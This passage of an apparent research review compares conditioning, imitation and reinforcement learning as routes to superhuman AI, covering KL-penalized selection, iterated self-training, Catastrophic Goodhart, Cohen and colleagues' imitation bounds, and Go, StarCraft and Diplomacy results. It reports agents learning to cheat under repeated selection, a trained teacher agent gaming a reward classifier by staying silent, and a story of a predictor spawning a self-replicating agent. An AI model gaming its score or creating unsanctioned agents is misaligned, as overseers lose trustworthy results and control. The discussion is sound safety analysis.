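Define a new distribution P*(x) = P₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the developer's objective into

β × log Z − β × KL(P, P*).

Z doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the best P is P*. This is the Bayesian update that Korbak and colleagues describe, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof to simulate reinforcement learning on black-box agents, whose weights the user cannot retrain.

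Filtering samples from the base model can also produce P*. Suppose a judge always accepts an output with the highest possible score, and accepts any other with probability exp(−gap/β), where the gap is how far its score falls below the highest. The accepted outputs then follow exactly the distribution P*. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all samples, the 1/*p* limit applies as before.

A small β makes the judge very strict. Suppose one output in a million scores 10 and the rest score zero. The rare output's probability rises to about 2% with β = 1, and to 99.8% with β = 0.5. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% could raise it to at most one in ten thousand. Exponential weighting can therefore move much further from ordinary behavior in favor of a very high score.

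The equivalence supports opposite conclusions. Korbak and colleagues credit the method's success to Bayesian inference and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They point out that maximizing reward without a penalty degrades language models, while generative distributional control, which uses no reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimizing a slightly different divergence. Someone who worries about optimization can instead conclude that if penalized reinforcement learning at a small β is dangerous, so is the Bayesian update that gives the same distribution.

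However, the proof describes an ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. Hubinger and colleagues accept the equivalence but note that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why the average score in such training rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

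### Ten mild selections

Several mild requests might take a model as far as one extreme request, without any of them looking abnormal at the time. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Sam Marks, 2022) proposes a scheme of this kind. The scheme starts with a return-conditioned agent trained on human play, which Marks expects to reach the upper end of human ability but not go far beyond it. The agent then acts in its environment, adds its own results to its training data, and aims for the top 5% of the scores so far, a target that rises as the scores improve.

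Marks illustrates the appeal of conditioning with two ways to generate a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while a model trained on captioned pictures and conditioned on the caption "cat" produces a normal cat. Similarly, people demonstrating a task avoid knocking over vases even if the score ignores vases, and an agent that imitates them will usually avoid it too. Marks accepts that this protection may fade in the second phase, when the agent learns from itself. After long enough, it could come to treat broken vases, or deception, as both normal and high-scoring.

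Repetition quickly weakens the limit on risk. Suppose that after each round the agent perfectly reproduces the top 5% of its previous results and adds nothing new. Two rounds leave the top 0.25% of the original results, and ten leave a fraction of 0.05^10, or about 10^−13. That is the same as one quantilizer with *q* = 10^−13, or 43 bits of optimization pressure. A disaster that started with a one-in-a-million chance could reach 16% after four rounds, and after five its probability could be anything up to 100%.

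Retraining makes this much selection pressure practical. A single selection at 10^−13 would need about ten trillion samples per success. With retraining, the agent can keep 10,000 results in each of ten rounds using only 200,000 samples per round, or two million in all. Retraining also introduces behavior that the original model would practically never have produced. Real networks copy their data imperfectly, and Marks expects these imperfections to drive much of the early exploration. The next round selects from the new behavior, so the 1/*p* guarantee relates each model only to the one before it and no longer ties it closely to the human data.

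The scores are essential because, as one commenter on the post pointed out, a model trained on its own unfiltered samples, with no outside environment to score them, should not change on average. With selection added, the procedure closely resembles the cross-entropy method, an established optimization algorithm that samples candidates, refits its distribution to the best few percent, and repeats. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) offers a variant that optimizes the expected value rather than a quantile. This matters when scores are noisy, since a method that keeps only the top few percent can favor a gamble over a reliably good choice.

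The main dispute in the comments was about how quickly the agent's behavior could change. A critic argued that it could change at once if the agent happened to find a way to cheat, because a single score of 10,000 after thousands of ordinary scores would teach the agent that its picture of a top score was wrong. Marks replied that the target comes from a stored record of past episodes rather than the agent's own guess, and that the agent learns to act as it did in high-scoring episodes, not to do whatever makes a high score most likely. If the record holds 10,000 episodes and one involves cheating, the top 5% contains 499 honest episodes and one dishonest one, so an agent that imitates them faithfully will cheat about 0.2% of the time.

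Marks seems to be right about the first step, but cheating rises quickly after that. If each new round's training data comes entirely from the latest agent, the rate of cheating goes from 0.2% to 4%, then to 80%, then to 100%. Developers would have two rounds in which cheating was visible but uncommon, which is useful if someone is inspecting the results. Marks also suggests always drawing half of the training data from the original human demonstrations. Once the agent outscores people, though, the top 5% of the mixture contains no human demonstrations, only the top 10% of the agent's own results. In this idealized version, the pressure falls from 4.3 bits a round to 3.3, and cheating still takes over by the fourth round.

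### Whether good answers are dangerous in themselves

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, recommended Marks's post but doubted that the scheme avoids the basic problem. Steiner thought conditioning was better than reinforcement learning from human feedback for current language models, because it preserves the variety of their answers and lets a user ask for a rating that people regularly get. Asking for such a rating exploits the raters' weaknesses less than asking for the highest possible one. But Steiner expected the exploitation to grow with the score, and thought the highest-scoring strategies were dangerous however they were found. Steiner was unsure how useful conditioning would be for AI that acts in the world, where variety matters less.

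Steiner was drawing on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay that makes its case mainly through a story. In the story, the reader has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human, but with no wants, no memory and only about ten seconds of connected thought at a time. The reader asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. If the reader runs this program, it may crash or place a lot of orders. It may also start revising and coordinating copies of itself until it becomes a powerful agent.

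According to the essay, a good answer involved creating an agent because agents are effective tools for many purposes, and the model had no hidden wish to create one. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling another model. If the user wants only advice about a paperclip factory, the best advice may involve self-replicating nanotechnology. So consulting a system can be dangerous even if it has no harmful motives.

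A commenter on the essay objected that it presents a high-level intuition as an argument, and that agency and the power to optimize are clearly not independent. The story also combines two different amounts of selection. Plenty of programmers could write the short program, so asking for it involves little selection pressure. The danger begins when the program runs and repeatedly selects among its own results, as Marks's agent does. A user who reads the program and declines to run it, as the reader in the story does, avoids this danger. The essay is more convincing about answers that people cannot check or that are dangerous to know, but it doesn't estimate how improbable a request must be before such answers appear. Some requests seem safe even under great pressure because the output is so limited. An extremely precise measurement, for example, may require alarming abilities but produces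 only a number.

### When errors in the score have long tails

Whether hard selection finds good work or flaws in the score depends partly on how often the score is wildly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as the sum of true value and error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

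They prove that, with heavy-tailed error, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, yet produce no more true value than the base model. Such a model shifts a little probability onto enormous errors. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average score, but only 0.15 nats of KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the score, but only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above x were e^−x, a light tail, either change would add about 10 nats.

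Plain conditioning is much safer than the 0.15-nat change at the same distance from the base model. That change makes large errors ten million times as likely. A condition that moved the distribution by 0.15 nats would have a probability of 0.86, so it could not make any outcome more than about 1.16 times as likely. A small KL divergence is therefore a weaker assurance of safety than a high probability of the condition.

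Conditioning has the same problem at high pressure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of outputs that score above a threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. An output can pass a very high threshold because the work is excellent or because the error is huge. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, it exceeds 10 with probability below 10^−23, while the error in the example above exceeds 10 once in a thousand times. Nearly all the outputs that pass are therefore ordinary work whose scores contain a large error.

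This weakens the case that conditioning is powerful more than the case that it is safe, because the selected outputs are no worse than unselected ones. Selection would be dangerous only if large errors were linked to harm. Kwa and colleagues also prove that asking for higher scores yields ever more true value if errors are independent of true value, the errors have a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit.

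To see which case applies, they examined two reward models, networks trained to score text as people would. The larger model's scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores on random text. The larger model's scores on random text were less clear. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a poor trade for an optimizer. A pass-or-fail test, or any other score with fixed limits, also rules out the worst case.

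Neither finding settles the matter. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and some real quantities, such as financial returns, do have heavy tails. Capping a trading agent's score would remove the long tail, but also the agent's incentive to avoid enormous losses. Light tails aren't enough either if error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for mediocre work, so hard selection returns mediocre work. They suspect that such a dependence explains why optimizing against real reward models eventually reduces quality even though their tails look light.

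### When the model is unsure what people would do

All these limits are relative to the model's base distribution, which may differ from human behavior. If people never take some action, multiplying its probability by 1/*p* leaves it at zero. But training only on human behavior can't rule out that people would take the action, so the model assigns it a small probability, which selection can increase. Cohen and colleagues base their argument on this difference.

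The gap can exist even when the model is very accurate. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the model gives pressing it a one in a thousand chance. By KL divergence, the model describes people very well. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some event that has never happened, and maximizes the score from then on. Both make the same predictions about the past data, so the second gets less weight only because its program needs an extra clause. If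 the clause takes D bits, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least 2^−D times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore start maximizing after the event, and continue for any length of time, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about D bits, however decent the demonstrators were.

More data helps very slowly. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have not yet occurred and could serve as a trigger. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

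The test used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the imitator and as the student in a conversation. An agent was trained to play the teacher and rewarded when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens, or short pieces of text. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the full reward, and after some silence Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

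Ten nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model while moving far from how people behave. Spreading the same allowance over a longer conversation did not make silence less frequent, so, as with the 40 decisions, the total matters more than the amount per step.

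The theorem and the experiment support different parts of the case. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is the theorem's ideal imitator, and that their agent's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing the score. The clause in the proof must also contain a search procedure and a description of the score, which probably takes hundreds of bits even in terse code. Six or even 40 bits of pressure would fall well short. The experiment shows that 14 bits can be enough to produce much simpler bad behavior, although it tested a trained agent and not a filter on Mixtral's samples.

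Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true hypothesis, an action the demonstrators would never take gets zero probability, and selection cannot raise it. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the agent stops and asks a person for help. Cohen and others had already proved that these requests become rarer over time.

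No one yet knows how to efficiently compute such an imitator, or even a trustworthy approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that an agent that avoids radically inhuman behavior may miss the best strategies. They hope for decently superhuman performance and don't claim to achieve the best possible.

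## The case that only reinforcement learning goes far beyond humans

Some people doubt that harder requests can take a model well past the best humans. They think a system can get there only through reinforcement learning, by trying things and learning from the results.

### What human data leaves out

The broadest version of the case is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitation has made language models competent at a wide range of tasks. But they argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. They add that existing data can't contain theorems and technologies beyond current human understanding.

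A model trained on human data also learns human mistakes. If it were trained on what people thought 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and if it were trained on what they thought 300 years ago, it might use Newton's mechanics. Conditioning the later model on excellent physics might only produce excellent Newtonian physics. Silver and Sutton point out that people moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. A supporter of conditioning could answer that the scientists who made these advances started with much the same beliefs as their contemporaries, so a model that predicted those scientists well enough would make the advances too. But the model would also have to predict the results of their experiments, and old texts may not contain enough information for that.

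Reinforcement learning doesn't escape the limit if people supply the rewards by judging ideas in advance. When an expert rates a proposal before anyone tries it, the system can't learn that an idea the expert dislikes would have worked. A model conditioned on experts' approval also inherits their blind spots, however high a rating the user requests. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences instead, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it rather than what an expert thought of the recipe. But measured consequences such as exam results, profits and heart rates are only proxy scores, so Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to keep adjusting which measurements count.

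Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a computer-checkable formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how a system can generate training data far beyond what humans supplied. It doesn't show that the system can surpass the mathematicians who wrote the original proofs, because an Olympiad medal is well within human ability.

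### Doing what nobody has done

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued since about 2020 that powerful AI will need reinforcement learning. He defended the claim in a 2025 discussion of *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post that recommends a form of conditioning in which developers label examples of ordinary human and aligned AI behavior in the training data, then ask the model for the aligned kind. The post advises against using reinforcement learning for alignment because the learner will exploit any flaw in the ratings. Byrnes replied that if powerful AI requires reinforcement learning, avoiding it means not building powerful AI.

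Byrnes's example was an AI that thinks of an original business, founds it and builds it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. A defender of the post offered a general way to replace reinforcement learning by turning the rating system into a pass-or-fail test, applying it to many examples like the desired behavior, training a model on the results, and conditioning on a pass. Byrnes asked where the examples would come from. If the business is truly original, nobody has tried it, so there is nothing to label. Jeff Bezos had not founded any company before Amazon, and Byrnes thinks human brains do this by running their own reinforcement learning on a lifetime of thoughts, far too many for anyone to write down or rate.

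Byrnes then proposed a test using a version of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. The challenge was to build a program that plays this game much better than any unassisted human, using only a few person-years of work. The only method Byrnes could think of was to have a program learn by playing itself. Another commenter suggested an easier method, which was to change the rules in a chess engine from before 2017 and adjust the values it gives to rooks and bishops. Byrnes conceded that this would probably work, but thought the point would still hold for a modified version of Go.

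The old engine in that reply searches ahead using a formula that people wrote, and learns nothing. So reinforcement learning isn't the only way to exceed human ability. But a search for winning moves is also a maximizer, so it doesn't help anyone trying to avoid one. The question about examples also has a possible answer short of full reinforcement learning. Sam Marks expected conditioning on human play alone to stop near the top of human skill. In Marks's scheme, the agent acts, records its scores, and learns to imitate its best attempts. Byrnes's argument therefore supports the need for trial and error better than the need for any particular training method. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* also pointed out that Byrnes had not explained why imitation could never lead to discoveries far from what people already know.

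### When a machine can't copy a person

In an early essay, *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to imitation for a different reason. A machine may be unable to match a person exactly, even if it is better than the person in many ways. Christiano did not think human weakness was the main obstacle, because people who do a task badly can do it with help from an AI, and a second AI can learn to imitate the pair.

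In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person sometimes knocks the pile over but never takes ten seconds to stack it.

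Suppose instead that people stack the blocks slowly one time in a million. A robot that always fails is about 3 nats from human behavior, while one that always succeeds slowly is about 14 nats away, so failure is still the better imitation. Conditioning on a slow success would give the right behavior, but it would take 20 bits of selection pressure. Asking the robot to do the task in its own way is therefore already an extreme request, even though the result is worse than what people achieve.

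Christiano saw maximization as the sensible fallback, and the only one researchers understood well. The robot could maximize the result itself, or a person's rating of how well it carried out the intended actions. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* tries to avoid maximization by having the person perform the task in a way the machine can easily copy. This limits the pair to what both can do, which may be much less than either can do alone. That is a serious disadvantage for any design that has to compete with a system free to use all its abilities. The problem is smaller for language models, which copy people's writing far better than the robot copies people's hands, but it remains whenever a model would reason best in steps no person would take.

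### Imitation against self-play in Go

Go provides the clearest measurements. DeepMind (2017) explains that early versions of AlphaGo learned first from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. For the first version, DeepMind trained one network to predict expert moves, then refined a copy of it by reinforcement learning. When the two networks played each other without looking ahead, the refined one won more than 80% of the games. Yet the network trained only on expert moves worked better inside the full program, which uses a network's suggestions to decide which moves to examine. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

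AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started with a network that played at random and gave it only the rules. For every move in its practice games, the program simulated 1,600 continuations, guided by the network's suggested moves and estimates of who was winning. The move chosen after this search was usually much stronger than the network's first suggestion. The researchers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, then used the improved network to guide the next round of games.

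For comparison, DeepMind trained a network identical to the self-taught player's on a database of human games. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in games it had not seen, a record at the time. It started out stronger than the self-taught player, but the self-taught player overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught player remained worse at predicting human moves even as it became much better at Go. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

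A larger version trained for 40 days. The researchers rated it against earlier programs, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | For initial training | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | For initial training | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | For initial training | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | None | 3,055 |

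The result strongly supports the claim that imitation has a ceiling, at least for a network that copies typical expert play. Silver and colleagues did not test conditioning such a network on winning or on an exceptional rating. Starting from human games was not a great handicap, since AlphaGo Master did so, then improved by reinforcement learning and beat top professionals 60–0 online. Master was rated 327 points below AlphaGo Zero, but that gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the human data hurt, because Master also used hand-designed board features.

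Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. Without search, its network is rated 2,130 Elo points lower, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network also learned from the better moves that search found during training, so search contributed more than this comparison shows.

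The training method also makes imitation and reinforcement learning harder to distinguish. At each step, AlphaGo Zero's network learns by predicting moves, as the human-trained network does, but the moves come from an improved version of itself. Repeated imitation can evidently go far beyond people if each round provides something better to imitate, which Marks's scheme also tries to do.

### Staying close to human play in StarCraft and Diplomacy

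Human data plays a larger role in more complicated games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy video game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that this imitator rated above 84% of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final version rated above 99.8% of them.

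This is a large gain, but it leaves AlphaStar among the best players and not clearly beyond them. The researchers also kept using human data throughout training, penalizing the system for moving away from the imitator's choices and often having it follow an opening strategy taken from a human game. They found human data critical to good performance, because the game allows so many actions that a system exploring from scratch rarely discovers useful strategies.

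Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players have to cooperate to get ahead. In the no-press version, they can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent entirely by self-play. The method produced superhuman play in a two-player variant. In the full game, however, an agent can learn to cooperate well with copies of itself and still misread other players. The agent's strategy there was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, and the paper concludes that self-play alone may not be enough.

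The same group's *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) added a penalty for departing from human play. The agent's rule for choosing actions has the same form as the Bayesian update that Korbak and colleagues describe, so the agent in effect chooses actions from a model of human play conditioned on doing well. The researchers entered two versions, called Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every human who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third under a rating model.

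Diplodocus is the best evidence here against the idea that a system must abandon human behavior to beat strong humans. Staying close to human play made the agent stronger because it had to work with people. But it learned its expected scores through reinforcement learning and planned ahead during play, so it doesn't show that human data alone would have been enough. The margin was also modest, with one person ranked between its two versions. In Go, where players don't need an opponent's cooperation, the program with no human data went much further beyond human strength.

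### Mathematics and research in 2026

Frontier systems have since outperformed the best people on some much more open-ended problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven in mathematics that carry a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if every agent worked throughout.

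The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still completed a proof that nobody had published, but an important idea came from outside the system.

OpenAI released a much broader set of results on October 6. According to Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project reported in November that about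 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

On the same day, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes them in *The Mathocalypse*. Most experts had believed that no multiplication algorithm could beat *n* log *n*, so a model that only reproduced expert opinion would have been unlikely to look for a faster one.

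Research judgment is harder to score than a proof. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they would have matched the best experts only three or four months earlier.

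The mathematics results show performance beyond the best demonstrators more clearly than the results in *TasteVal*, which compares against the best people the researchers recruited. These results are weaker evidence of performance beyond max human, since an ideal team of mathematicians might have solved many of the same problems given five years.

### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

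Little is public about how OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models. Models are usually trained first to predict human text, then to imitate selected examples, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Outsiders can only guess how computing power is divided between these stages. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, gives 20% as one estimate of the share for reinforcement learning, but says it could be over 50%. Anthropic (December 2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, but that limit doesn't show how much of the total was reinforcement learning.

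The number of agents can explain part of the September result. If 10,000 agents work independently and a computer checks their proofs, the process acts as a filter with about 13 bits of selection pressure, so a success that one agent would reach once in 10,000 attempts becomes more likely than not. Agents that build on one another's partial results can do better. But most of the October problems got a single prompt each, so a huge team isn't always necessary, though a single prompt can still start a lot of reasoning.

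Most of what a language model knows comes from pre-training. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, points out that pre-training gives the model something to learn from every token, while reinforcement learning often gives it only a pass or fail at the end of an attempt hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning offers about a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computation. This estimate compares the most a model could learn from each source, and it may actually learn much less.

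Byrnes illustrates the same point by counting bits of selection. Suppose pre-training raises the chance of completing some task from one in 10^100 to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Pre-training supplies 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. In this example, anyone who can recognize a success could skip reinforcement learning and sample about a thousand answers instead.

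Sampling works less well on long tasks. Byrnes also considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. The base model gets each step right 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95%. The chance of solving the problem then rises from one in 10^20 to about 36%. Byrnes would not call this a new kind of solution, because the base model could already take every step. But a user who filtered complete attempts would in practice never find a successful one. If something could check each step, about 200 sampled steps would be enough.

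The example suggests a more modest case for reinforcement learning. The base distribution may contain far better work than people have produced, so conditioning could reach it in principle, but only training or a step-by-step search can reach it with a practical amount of compute. Experiments that compare a base model with its trained version are needed to test whether language models work this way.

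Counting information can also understate the importance of reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a short program can contain an entire learning algorithm, while a long list of bakeries and their pastries can be useless. Similarly, a small change in how a model reasons may matter more than a large stock of facts. Another commenter asked why developers would devote a fifth of their computing power to something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that the change from reinforcement learning is small but makes models much better at what the companies care about, and that nobody knows a more efficient way to get it without a stronger model to copy.

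Byrnes still sees a great difference between this and Go. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go and chess after at most a few days of training. Language models, in his view, start with existing human knowledge and modify it a little. A commenter objected that mathematical discoveries very often consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes, writing before the results of September and October, replied that this is true only of small enough steps. Mathematicians could quickly understand a recent AI-generated result on the unit distance problem, in geometry, using concepts they already had, but number theory as a whole took centuries to build.

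The later results in mathematics make Byrnes's "a little" harder to defend, but they don't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning was responsible. Mathematics suits both, because it has a vast human literature and answers that a computer can check. Byrnes had said it was still unclear whether checkable rewards alone could take a language model into a field far from anything people have thought about. A better test would be a general system that learns with no human data, as AlphaGo Zero did. Silver's new company is trying to build one but has not yet done so. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes a system with no pre-training that could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

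## What a model gains by averaging and combining many people's work

A model that only imitates people can sometimes beat all of them, contrary to what the case for reinforcement learning assumes. It learns from many people at once, and they make different mistakes and know different things. This can happen even if nobody gives the model a score to maximize or asks it for an unusually good result.

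### Why plain sampling falls short

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the developers of Allie) says that a model "transcends" when it outperforms every expert who produced its training data. In the paper's setting, *k* experts answer questions, and each answer earns a reward. For each training question, a randomly chosen expert gives the answer. The model has unlimited data and learns the pattern of answers perfectly. It transcends if its average reward on a test is higher than the best single expert's.

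A model that samples from what it has learned can't do this. Its probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* is the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / *k*

The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts answer 40%, 50% and 60% of questions correctly, the model answers 50% correctly.

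Lowering the sampling temperature can remove this limit. The usual formula for a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below one makes likely answers more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the model comes to always give the most likely answer, which is the one the experts would choose by vote. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula that gives the same result as the temperature approaches zero.

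Suppose that two experts each give the right answer 45% of the time, and that when they are wrong, one always gives answer A and the other always gives answer B. Each expert is usually wrong, but a model that averages them gives the right answer a probability of 45% and each wrong answer only 27.5%. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the model's accuracy from 45% at a temperature of 1 to 57% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.1.

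A model can gain even more by averaging specialists. Suppose ten experts each answer perfectly in a different one of ten equally common fields and guess at random among 20 options in the other nine. Each expert is right 14.5% of the time, and so is a model that samples from their average. But in every field, that average gives the right answer a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer 4.5%, so a model that always picks the most likely answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperatures beats the best expert if and only if always picking the most likely answer does.

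Voting can also make a model less accurate. If 55% of people make the same mistake and the rest are right, a model that samples normally is right 45% of the time, but at zero temperature it always repeats the mistake.

### Chess players who blunder differently

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on text records of online chess games. The models received no board positions, rules or player ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three strengths of Stockfish.

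The first two models reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but neither surpassed its data at a temperature of 1. The third model did not surpass its data at any temperature.

The improvement came mainly from a small share of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to compare the first model's moves at near-zero temperature with those it would normally have sampled in the same games. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If they blunder in different ways, a vote removes many of the blunders. The remaining moves aren't especially strong, since the model chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

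The paper attributes the third model's failure to less diverse data. In positions common enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 chose from a narrower range of moves than players rated up to 1300, who varied less than players rated up to 1000. The paper suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble an error-prone 2000-rated player. Most of what the 1500-rated players lack is knowledge that none of them has, so a vote among them can't supply it.

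This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary diversity while keeping skill constant. The two successful models also stopped at about the same rating, which may be near the limit for such small models playing from text alone. Allie offers some support at higher ratings, since it fell well short of the requested rating when it always chose its most probable move.

The first model outplayed everyone it had learned from, but it was still only roughly an average Lichess player. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but they did not compare those models with the people who wrote the training text.

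### Finding the expert and combining two experts

Many people pick up the same misconceptions, so their errors often coincide. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes skill denoising, which is the voting effect, from two other ways a model can surpass the people who produced its data. In skill selection, the model answers as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

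They tested all three on invented facts. They took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced its entries with fictional names, and created artificial experts that each knew some facts and held false beliefs about others. Each expert wrote paragraphs about its beliefs. They then trained a language model on these paragraphs and tested whether it completed sentences correctly.

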